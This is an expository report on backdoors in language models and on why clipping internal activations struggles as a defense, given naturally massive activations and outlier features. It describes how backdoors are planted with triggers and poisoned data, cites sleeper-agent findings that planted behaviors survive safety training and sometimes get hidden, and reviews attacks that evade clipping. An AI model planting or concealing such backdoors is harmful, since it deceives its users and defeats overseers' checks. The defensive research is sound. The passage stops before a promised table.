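# Massive activations and outlier features in large language models as obstacles to clipping backdoors

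## Backdoors, hidden states and clipping

A backdoor is a behavior planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or writing style. Some defenses try to disable backdoors by clipping the network's internal values, which means capping them at a set limit. These defenses are based on image classifiers, where a trigger tends to push certain neurons far above the range they reach on ordinary inputs. A cap at the top of that range should therefore block the trigger's influence without affecting the model's other behavior. Clipping is harder to apply to large language models because they produce enormous internal values on ordinary text too, and some of those values are essential to the model.

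### How an attacker plants a backdoor

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. Khilar fine-tuned an open model (trained it further) to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. When a user asks the finished model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question.

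To plant a backdoor, in the notation of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker chooses a trigger *t* and a function *g(x, t)* that applies it to a prompt *x*. The attacker pairs each altered prompt with the response the trigger should produce, mixes these pairs into clean training data, and trains the model in the usual way. This takes few poisoned examples. The paper's main experiments used 200, alongside 20,000 clean ones.

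Triggers vary widely. Iwahana and colleagues used a meaningless string of letters, Shakespearean style and a fixed sentence structure, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also lists rare tokens, inserted sentences and changes to single characters. This variety matters for any defense that looks for a spike. A spike might appear at the one or few tokens that a trigger word occupies, but a style runs through the whole prompt, so there is no obvious place for one.

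Ordinary retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the "sleeper agents" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues, in which planted behaviors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behavior). Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing their triggers, which hid the behavior instead of removing it.

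### What the defender has to work with

The typical defender has downloaded a finished model and does not know whether anyone has tampered with it. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender of an image classifier has the model and a small set of clean samples, but neither the training data nor an unattacked model for comparison. Because the model may not have been attacked, the defense must also do little harm to a clean one.

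Work on language models makes similar assumptions. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) assumes that the defender has full access to the model's internals and may also have a small verified clean set. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) assumes a clean test set but no trusted clean copy of the model. Other work gives the defender more. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kind of misbehavior the attacker wants, and Khilar's auditor has the original model from before fine-tuning and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions. From here on, this report uses the stricter setting, in which the defender has a possibly compromised model and a little clean text, can inspect and alter the model's internals, and does not know the trigger.

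The vocabulary of Khilar's main model has 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. There are about six billion billion sequences of that length, far too many for a defender to try. A cap on internal values is attractive because the defender doesn't need to guess the trigger. The defender sets the cap once from clean data and hopes that any trigger will produce values that exceed it.

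### Measuring the attack and the damage

A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker intended. Its clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that it handles correctly. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 100% and unchanged clean accuracy, because a drop in ordinary performance would reveal the tampering. Khilar's working backdoors have an attack success rate near 100% and leave clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

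A successful defense lowers the attack success rate without changing clean accuracy. Both measures need some interpretation for models that write free text. Iwahana and colleagues study backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They count an attack as successful if keyword matching finds no refusal in the response, and they replace clean accuracy with a helpfulness score from 0 to 10, assigned by another language model.

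If clipping damages a model so badly that it produces gibberish, the keyword test counts the output as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. If the attacker had wanted one specific sentence instead, the same gibberish would count as a failed attack and the defense would look perfect. The attack success rate therefore means little without a measure of how well the model still works. For classifiers, Wang and colleagues also report how often the repaired model assigns a triggered image to its true class, which a broken model can't do.

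For language models the usual measure of health is perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it, for a text of tokens x₁ to x_t, as

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where p(x_i | x_{<i}) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options each time. A model that spread its bets evenly over Khilar's vocabulary would score 49,152. For a sense of a healthy value, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured 5.47 on Wikipedia text for LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters from Meta. Perplexity on clean text does not register a backdoor at all, since the backdoor is silent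 there. Its use is to show what a defense costs.

### One token through one layer

Following a single token through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, shows what a cap would act on. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of Meta's Llama models, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. The sizes below are for LLaMA-3.2-1B and come from *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

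The model first uses a lookup table to convert each token into a list of *d* = 2,048 numbers. The lists for all tokens in the text form the hidden state, which has one row per token and one column per feature dimension. Each layer takes in a hidden state and outputs another of the same shape. We write **x** for one token's row.

**Normalization.** The layer begins by rescaling the row to a standard size. Llama models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to an older method. With the small constant ε that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero, it is

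$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x})_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2+\epsilon}}\; g_j$$

Here g_j is a learned gain for dimension *j*. The denominator is the root mean square of the row, so the result depends almost entirely on the proportions between the numbers in **x**, and doubling them all leaves it practically unchanged.

Because RMSNorm divides each row by its root mean square, clipping one very large number in the hidden state can change everything else the next block reads from that token. For example, with all gains set to 1, the row (1, 1, 1, 100) has a root mean square of about 50, and RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2). Capping the large value at 10 lowers the root mean square to about 5, and the normalized row becomes roughly (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 2). After normalization, the capped value is almost the same as it was without the cap, but the other three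 are about ten times larger.

**Attention.** Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer multiplies each normalized row by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token *t* takes from an earlier token *s* (or from itself), it compares the query of *t* with the key of *s* and passes the scores through a function called softmax:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp\left(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_r/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

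where d_head is the length of the query and key. The weights α are positive and add up to one, so a token cannot decline to attend; it can only choose where its attention goes. The exponential makes the choice sharp. Adding 3 to a score multiplies that token's weight, relative to the others, by about 20. The layer then averages the values with these weights. It does all this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and a final matrix combines the results into a row **u** of 2,048 numbers.

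**The feed-forward block.** The layer adds **u** to **x**, normalizes the sum, and hands the result **h** to the feed-forward block, which treats each token separately. The block first expands the row to *m* = 8,192 numbers and then compresses it again:

$$\mathbf{a} = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h})\odot(W_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h}),\qquad \mathbf{y} = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{a}$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Each of the 8,192 entries of **a** is the output of one neuron.

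The row that leaves the layer is **x** + **u** + **y**. Each block adds to the row instead of overwriting it. If an early block adds a very large number to some dimension, the number stays there until a later block adds its negative.

### Two places to put a cap

The word "activation" has two meanings in this literature. Wang and colleagues clip the outputs of neurons. Sun, Chen and colleagues use "activation" for a single value in the hidden state and explicitly exclude the intermediate values inside the blocks. A defense designed for one kind of activation does not automatically work for the other.

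The output of the feed-forward block is a weighted sum of the columns of W_down, one column per neuron, with the neuron outputs as weights. Capping a neuron's output limits the contribution of its whole column, which may touch all 2,048 dimensions of the hidden state, but the cap affects only what this one block adds. A cap on the hidden state changes a single dimension, but it acts on the running total, including what earlier layers added, and every later layer receives the altered value.

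Mao and colleagues trace the largest hidden-state values in LLaMA-3.2-1B to an early feed-forward block, where a single neuron's column dominates the output. Capping that neuron would shrink those values before they reached the hidden state. A defender who clips neurons instead of the hidden state therefore still has to deal with naturally large values.

### The clipping operation

Clipping replaces any activation beyond a bound *b* with the bound itself. The one-sided version limits only positive values:

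$$\text{clip}(x) = \min(x, b)$$

The two-sided version limits the magnitude and keeps the sign:

$$\text{clip}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\cdot\min(|x|, b)$$

With *b* = 10, the one-sided and two-sided clips both turn 50 into 10 and leave 3 unchanged. Only the two-sided clip changes −50, turning it into −10.

An upper bound alone is enough for many image classifiers, because their neurons use ReLU, a function whose output is never negative. When Wang and colleagues tested a network whose neurons can go negative without limit, they needed a lower bound as well. In Llama models, both neuron outputs and hidden-state values can go negative in the same way. A neuron's output is a product whose second factor can take either sign. Of the two largest hidden-state values in LLaMA2-7B, one is positive and the other is about −1,500, which an upper bound alone would miss.

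The defender sets the clipping bound using calibration data, the clean examples available to them. They might use one bound for the whole model or a separate one for each layer, dimension or neuron. The simplest rule is to use the largest value seen on the calibration data, on the assumption that anything higher is suspect.

In a language model, the largest hidden-state value may be an extreme outlier. Sun, Chen and colleagues define a massive activation as a single hidden-state value, found at very few tokens, that is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude. An outlier feature is a whole feature dimension with large values at many tokens and in many layers. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, require a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. Both kinds of outlier occur naturally on clean text, so a clipping defense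 has to allow for them.

The case for clipping in language models therefore depends on whether any bound can clip the spikes that a trigger causes and leave the natural outliers unchanged. If no bound can, it depends on how much of its ordinary ability the model loses when the natural outliers are clipped too.

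## Clipping experiments on image and text classifiers

Researchers developed clipping defenses on small classifiers, mostly between 2022 and 2024. Their experiments are the main evidence that triggers cause abnormally large activations, though they also found a few triggers that barely have this effect.

### Why a trigger should produce large activations

A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit, and picks the label with the highest one. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, found that a backdoored image classifier can reach unusually large margins for the class the attacker wants it to output.

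A trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the correct class to change a classifier's answer. A photo of a dog with a small patch in the corner still contains a dog, so the network learns to give the patch a great deal of weight, which is a kind of overfitting. According to Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, ReLU makes this possible. Its output has no upper limit, so a very strong signal can travel all the way through the network.

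Large margins are only indirect evidence about neurons. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured neuron activations directly in eleven backdoored image classifiers and one clean one. They selected the 1% of neurons in a late layer of each network that mattered most for triggered inputs, and recorded their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. The two sets of activations were indistinguishable in the clean network, but triggered images produced much larger values in the backdoored ones.

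This supports the premise, but Cheng and colleagues needed triggered images to find those neurons. A defender has no such images, so they have to cap every neuron and hope that capping the ones unrelated to the backdoor does little harm.

### Learning the bounds from clean images

The first defense of this kind, MMBM, came from the *MM-BD* paper. It gives each neuron its own upper bound and makes the bounds as low as it can while keeping the network's behavior on clean images intact. The same group's 2023 method, MMAC, changes what the bounds are for. Since the symptom of a backdoor is a large margin, Wang and colleagues choose bounds that limit margins directly. They minimize

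$$L(\mathbf{Z}) = \underset{x,\,c}{\text{mean}}\left[\bar f_c(x)-f_c(x)\right]^2+\lambda\;\underset{c}{\text{mean}}\;\max_{x'}\left[\bar f_c(x')-\max_{k\neq c}\bar f_k(x')\right]$$

where **Z** is the full set of bounds, f_c(x) is the original network's logit for class *c* on a clean image *x*, and f̄_c is the same logit after clipping. The first term penalizes any change in the logits on clean images. The second term penalizes the largest margin that any input at all can produce for each class. To find such inputs, the method starts from random images and repeatedly adjusts their pixels to increase the margin. It then lowers the bounds to shrink the margins it found, searches again, and so on. The weight λ rises as long as the clipped network stays accurate on the clean images, and falls when it doesn't.

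MMAC doesn't require knowledge of the target class and doesn't change the network's weights. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photos in ten classes, it used 50 clean images per class.

The table gives the attack success rates that Wang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over several attacked networks.

| Trigger | No defense | MMBM | MMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (a 3×3-pixel patch) | 99.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
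| Patch blended into the image | 95.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| WaNet (slight warping of the whole image) | 96.3 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for every image) | 94.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Clean-label (poisoned images keep their true labels) | 94.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Chessboard (a faint pattern over the whole image) | 99.3 | 81.8 | 26.2 |

Under the BadNet attack, MMAC lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 88.4%, and the clipped network gave 84% of the triggered images their true label. MMAC also lowered the accuracy of an unattacked network from 91.4% to 87.5%, so a defender who clips every downloaded model as a precaution loses about four points even on clean models. On other tasks, the loss was about one point for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and nearly five for a set of German road signs.

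### The chessboard exception

The chessboard trigger changes pixels by at most 3 out of 255, too little for a person to notice. Wang and colleagues plotted the largest activations for clean and triggered images. The BadNet patch pushed many of them far above the clean range, but the chessboard pushed them only slightly above it, which left little for a cap to cut off. With MMBM applied, the chessboard attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

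MMAC had a much lower average attack success rate of 26%, but the standard deviation across networks was 36 points, so it nearly eliminated the backdoor in some networks and left it largely working in others. When the attacker aimed the chessboard at a single source class instead of all of them, the average success rate after MMAC was 58%, with a standard deviation of about 40 points. A defender with one network can't tell which result they got, because they can't measure attack success without the trigger.

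Wang and colleagues got better results by using the clipped network as a detector. Their extension, MMDF, runs each image through both the original and the clipped network and measures how much the margin shrinks in the clipped one. If it shrinks far more than it does on clean images, MMDF discards the original prediction and uses the clipped network's highest-scoring class among those remaining. This reduced the chessboard attack's success rate to 0.5%. The correction requires a short list of alternative labels.

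Results from outside the group were weaker on CIFAR-10. In *PAD-FT*, Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) reran the 2022 clipping defense on a different network with the default settings of a public benchmark. After clipping, the BadNet attack still succeeded 28% of the time when 10% of the training images were poisoned, and 11% of the time when 5% were. Wang and colleagues had reported 1.5% for the same defense and the same kind of trigger. On CIFAR-100, the rerun brought the success rate of every attack below 1%. How well learned bounds work evidently depends on the details of the network and its training, even for the easy BadNet trigger.

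### One bound per neuron, or one rule for all

UNIT also learns a separate upper bound for each neuron, but it limits the drop in accuracy instead of searching for large margins. The defender has 5% of the clean training data and sets the limit, which is two percentage points by default. Each bound starts loose, at the neuron's mean activation plus four standard deviations. Over about 50 steps, UNIT lowers the bounds while training them on most of the clean images to preserve correct answers, and it checks accuracy on the rest. It tightens the bounds harder when the drop in accuracy is within the limit and eases off when it isn't.

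Cheng and colleagues first tried a much simpler method, setting every neuron's bound the same number of standard deviations above its mean. They tested it on a network with 92% clean accuracy against DFST, an attack whose trigger is a sunshine effect over the whole image.

- At 3.5 standard deviations, clean accuracy was 90% and the attack still succeeded 20% of the time.
- At 1.5 standard deviations, attack success fell to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%.
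- With a separately learned bound for each neuron, attack success was 4% and clean accuracy 91.6%.

The uniform rule fails because some neurons carry the backdoor, some carry only ordinary features, and some carry both. A rule strict enough to suppress the backdoor neurons also clips values that ordinary features depend on. UNIT can set a low bound on one neuron and leave another unchanged because it checks which cuts greatly reduce accuracy.

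The neurons with two functions also explain why clipping works better than zeroing. When Cheng and colleagues set excessive values to zero instead of to the bound, the average attack success rate over six attacks rose to 15%, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. After clipping, a neuron's value can still indicate that a feature is strongly present, while zeroing makes the feature appear absent.

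Across 14 attacks, UNIT lowered average attack success from 98.4% to 3.2% and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 91.8%. On unattacked networks, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points. The hardest of the 14 attacks, Adap-Blend, uses a trigger designed to give triggered and clean images similar activations inside the network, and it still succeeded 15% of the time. Calibration data matters most for triggers that are this hard to distinguish, and when UNIT had only 50 clean images in total, Adap-Blend succeeded 59% of the time.

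Like the chessboard trigger, two newer clean-label attacks, NARCISSUS and COMBAT, partly evaded UNIT. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these attacks shift activations too subtly for the bounds to catch. Clipping works when a trigger pushes neurons well outside their clean range, and becomes less effective as the gap narrows.

Both groups also tested attackers who know about the defense and try to narrow that gap. Against the strongest such attacker, MMAC's residual attack success rose to 53%, but the attacked network's accuracy before any defense had dropped to 78%, low enough to make a buyer suspicious. MMDF kept that attacker's success below 6%. UNIT kept attack success at or below 4.4% in all of its tests. The developers ran these tests themselves, all on patch-like triggers in small image classifiers, and the results provide little evidence about what a determined attacker could do to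 a large language model.

### Text classifiers

Most of these are convolutional networks, which are designed for images and have little in common with language models. Cheng and colleagues ran one test on a transformer, the image classifier ViT-base, in which they clipped its attention layers. Clipping reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 5.8% and accuracy from 98.4% to 95.2%.

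*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended clipping to text. Earlier defenses removed or replaced words in a suspicious text, which can't help when the trigger is a sentence structure. *BadActs* instead clips the outputs of the transformer blocks, so it caps the hidden state, whereas MMAC and UNIT cap neurons. It uses clean text to learn an interval for each feature dimension in each layer, keeps that interval as narrow as possible, and pulls values outside it back to it. A separate detector measures how abnormal an input is, using ranges of three standard deviations around each mean. Clipping to those ranges would cut off a language model's massive activations if the means and standard deviations were computed over all tokens together.

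Yi and colleagues tested only BERT-base, a text classifier with 110 million parameters. The LLaMA2-7B model from the previous section is more than sixty times larger. For a sentence-structure trigger on SST-2, a set of movie-review snippets labeled positive or negative, they report that the attack succeeded on 51.21% of triggered reviews and that the model labeled 51.21% of triggered reviews correctly. With only two labels, those figures should add up to 100%, so at least one is probably a misprint.

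A bigger gap for our purposes is that Yi and colleagues never state which token positions their statistics cover. They define one interval per layer and dimension, with no index for the token. One clue comes from a related defense, *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with *BadActs*. It used only the hidden state of [CLS], a special token that BERT places at the start of every text and that the classifier uses to make its prediction.

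If *BadActs* also clips only a summary row, it shows that clipping that row can work, but not what happens when the rows for individual words are clipped. If it pools all tokens, it uses the same interval for a value at every position, even if that value is normal at one position and abnormal at another. Anyone clipping a text generator has to decide whether to pool positions, because the model predicts a new token from each row in turn and has massive activations at only a few positions.

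Chen and colleagues' measurements show that triggered text stands out inside BERT. At each layer, they computed how far each text's [CLS] row lay from those of clean texts, then how often a random triggered text lay farther out than a random clean one. For a rare-word trigger on SST-2, this happened 54% of the time at the first layer, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 100% of the time from the seventh layer to the eleventh. For another attack, the pattern was reversed, with 100% in the first six layers and only 86% in the last. A defender who clipped a single layer could easily pick the wrong one.

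A hidden state can be far from those of clean text without containing any unusually large values, because the distance Chen and colleagues used takes account of how features vary together. If two features always rise and fall together on clean text, an input with one high and the other low is very far from the clean data, even though both values are within their usual ranges and a cap would not change them. The BERT results are therefore good evidence for detecting unusual hidden states but weaker evidence for clipping them. Later defenses also rely on more than the size of individual values. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, penalize movement toward the trigger, and Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, steer a text-generating model along corrective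 directions.

### From choosing a label to writing text

All these experiments used fairly small models that choose from a fixed set of labels, and measured the damage from clipping by accuracy. Each of these three conditions makes clipping easier than it would be in a text generator.

The argument for large activations depends on the trigger having to overpower strong evidence for another label, and a language model's backdoor may have less to overcome. In the capital-cities example from the previous section, the user has already suggested Quito, and the trigger only has to push the model toward agreeing. An attacker may also want general compliance with harmful requests rather than a particular word. Many different responses would then count as success, and there may be no single target with an unusually large margin.

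The number of possible outputs is also a practical problem for MMAC, which searches for a maximum margin for every class. Wang and colleagues report that this took 274 seconds for a ResNet-18, a small image network, with ten classes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of classes, a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens would take about two weeks, even before allowing for the much larger size of a language model. UNIT would be easier to adapt, since it needs only a measure of damage that it can keep within a set limit.

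A three-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't be used to predict how much clipping would degrade generated text, because accuracy depends only on which label is most likely. If clipping lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other label exceeds it, accuracy doesn't change. In a language model, the same drop at every token would raise perplexity from 1.1 to 2. A model that samples its text would then pick a different token half the time, and each of those tokens would become part of the input for the next.

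The clean activations in the image experiments were modest in size. MMAC sets every bound to 1 before adjusting them, which makes sense only if ordinary values are near that scale. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are far larger in magnitude.

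## Measurements of large activations in ordinary language models

Since 2024, researchers have measured the largest hidden-state values in several dozen openly released models. Anyone who wants to clip a language model's activations can use these results to work out how large normal activations are. All the measurements used clean text and models with no known backdoor.

### The size of the largest values

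Sun, Chen and colleagues fed short sentences to various models and ranked the activations in a middle layer's hidden state by magnitude. The table lists their figures for two of Meta's LLaMA2 models and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B.

| Rank by magnitude | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,622.0 | 1,264.0 | 7,100.0 |
| 2nd | 1,547.0 | 781.0 | 5,296.0 |
| 3rd | 802.0 | 51.0 | 1,014.5 |
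| 4th | 477.3 | 50.5 | 467.8 |
| 5th | 156.9 | 47.1 | 302.8 |
| 10th | 45.7 | 43.5 | 182.8 |
| 100th | 10.6 | 16.6 | 90.8 |
| Start of the top 1% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The LLaMA2-7B hidden state has about 40,000 values, from roughly ten tokens with 4,096 dimensions each. About 99% of them are below 1.1, and at most four count as massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues call their definition loose. They don't count the fifth value in the table, which is above 100 but only about 800 times the median, short of their threshold of 1,000.

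In LLaMA2-13B, a clear gap separates the natural outliers from the other values, since the second-largest value is 781 and the third is 51. Mixtral has no such gap for a defender to use. Its values fall from 7,100 through 1,014 and 303 to 91 at the hundredth rank. In LLaMA2-70B, the largest LLaMA2 model, magnitudes can exceed 15,000.

### From layer to layer

In a typical model, massive activations are absent from the first hidden states and have usually disappeared by the last. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then fade.

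This pattern arises because each block adds its output to the hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared each block's output with the running total in several Llama and Qwen models. They found that one or two early blocks add the huge values. The middle blocks change those dimensions by amounts typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values persist. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds the huge values and that of layer 31 removes them.

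The layer where massive activations first appear differs between model families but is early in all of these models. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found it at layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) puts it at layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues independently found the first large values in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B at the same layers.

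Oh and colleagues also found that the large values in Llama-3-8B were already present among the neuron outputs inside the early feed-forward block, before the block's output was added to the hidden state. This matches what Mao and colleagues found in a smaller Llama model.

Some models don't have this sudden jump. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, describe two broad patterns. In Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the largest activation rises sharply and then stays level, while in Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma models it grows more smoothly and is often highest in the later layers. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, saw the same upward trend in several Gemma models. They suggest that an extra normalization step after each block may cause it. In such models, the normal maximum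 at one layer is a poor guide to the normal maximum at another.

### Fixed dimensions

Within a given model, massive activations occur in the same few feature dimensions whatever the input. These are dimensions 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral. Mistral-7B, an earlier model from the same company as Mixtral, also has them in dimension 2070, which led Sun, Chen and colleagues to suspect that Mixtral started out as a copy of Mistral-7B.

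A defender can find these dimensions by running a few sentences through the model and treat them separately from the other four thousand or so. The positions of the affected tokens are harder to find.

### Which tokens carry them

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through each model and sorted the models into three groups:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token of the text has massive activations.
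- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first token has them, and so does the first period or line break.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters, such as commas, and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of".

In the second group, the number of massive activations depends on punctuation. LLaMA2-7B has four (two dimensions at each of two tokens) when the text contains a period or line break, and two when it contains neither. In LLaMA2-70B, numerals such as "2" have massive activations in some contexts, including dates, but not in others.

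Whether the first token produces massive activations depends much more on its position than on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text, one at a time. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there, and the share was above 98% in all seven Llama and Qwen models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts that the training data hardly covered. The tokens that produced massive activations at the start rarely did so at later positions.

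Attention sinks are tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. The usual sinks in language models are the same three kinds of token, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies.

Owen and colleagues found exceptions to these groups in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, which had massive activations at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". These are ordinary content words, so a defender can't assume that a large value at such a word is suspicious.

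### The beginning-of-sequence token

Many models are meant to run with a special beginning-of-sequence token, hidden from the user, in front of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. In some models, including or omitting the token determines where massive activations appear, or whether they appear at all.

Oh and colleagues tested this in Mistral-7B. Without the special token, the massive activations were at the first period, not the first word. When they put the special token at the start, the massive activations moved to it from the period. When they put it after the first period, both tokens had massive activations. The result without the special token conflicts with Sun, Chen and colleagues' grouping, in which the first word of the text has massive activations in Mistral-7B. Oh and colleagues used that team's published code, so the disagreement may come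 from the test sentence or the version of the model.

The effect is stronger in Google's models. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the special token was present. Gemma 3 models had them either way, but they were much smaller without the token. These comparisons used a single short test sentence. Every Gemma model also had worse perplexity on standard texts without the token, so leaving it out keeps the models from working normally.

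Calibration data for clipping must therefore go through the model exactly as real inputs will. If a defender calibrated Gemma-2-9B without the special token and then used the model with it, the activations at the start of every text would be far above the learned bounds.

### Nearly constant values

The largest activations hardly change from one text to another. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest had a mean of −1,507.0 and a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the size of the mean. For the two largest activations in LLaMA2-13B (−1,277.5 and −787.8), the figure is about 1%. Ordinary activations vary far more relative to their size. A typical position near the top 1% in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

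Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain this stability through the feed-forward block that produces the values. For tokens with massive activations, SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged, so each neuron's output, SiLU(W_gate **h**) times W_up **h**, is a product of two linear functions of the normalized row **h**. In the affected dimensions, the sum of these products has one dominant term:

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{h})^2$$

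Here y_k is the amount the block adds to dimension *k*, **s** is a unit vector, and λ_k is a constant determined by the block's weights. Massive activations occur in only a few dimensions because only those have a very large λ_k. These dimensions also share nearly the same **s**, so the block adds huge values to all of them at once when a token's row points along **s**, and almost nothing otherwise.

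The formula also accounts for the signs. A square is never negative, so the sign of λ_k alone determines whether dimension *k* goes up or down at every token. The ratio between two affected dimensions should also be the same at every token, and the LLaMA2-7B figures in the table above fit this. The model's four massive activations come from two dimensions at two tokens. The ratio of the first to the second (2,622 to 1,547) is 1.69, and that of the third to the fourth (802 to 477.3) is 1.68.

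Such regular values are easy to describe statistically. At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, a value in dimension 1415 or 2533 that differed from its mean by 30% would be very unusual. But the formula doesn't depend on what a token means, so it would apply equally to a token in a trigger. If an attacker's training happened to align the trigger's row with **s**, the resulting spike would have the usual dimensions, signs and ratios. None of these studies tested whether that can happen.

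### Outlier features

Outlier features are the second kind of natural outlier. An outlier feature is a column of the hidden state that is large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single number.

Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether outlier features and massive activations occur in the same dimensions of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it met the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, given earlier, on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, and none of these dimensions had massive activations.

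The criterion for outlier features requires a magnitude of at least 6 at 6% of tokens, which is about 246 tokens in a text of 4,096. Dimension 1415 in LLaMA2-7B fails it because the dimension is very large at only one or two tokens and ordinary at almost all the others. The outlier features meet the criterion with much smaller values. Only a hundred or so of the 40,000 values in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state above exceed 10.6, so the outlier features there must mostly be around 10 or lower.

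A cap that clips only the massive activations would change one or two tokens by a large amount. Lowering the cap enough to clip outlier features would also change many other tokens slightly.

Other researchers don't always distinguish massive activations from outlier features. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, for example, credit Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations. The fixed threshold of 6 suits some models better than others. In the layer that Chen, Tian and colleagues report for Gemma-3-4B, a tenth of all values exceed 461, so a magnitude of 6 is not unusual there.

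### Differences between recent models

Chen, Tian and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. In their main analysis, they ran 24 model versions from eight families on the same 5,000 text samples, about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, books and multilingual text. In 22 of the 24, the largest value anywhere in the network was in the hidden state rather than inside a block. The table shows some of the peaks they report.

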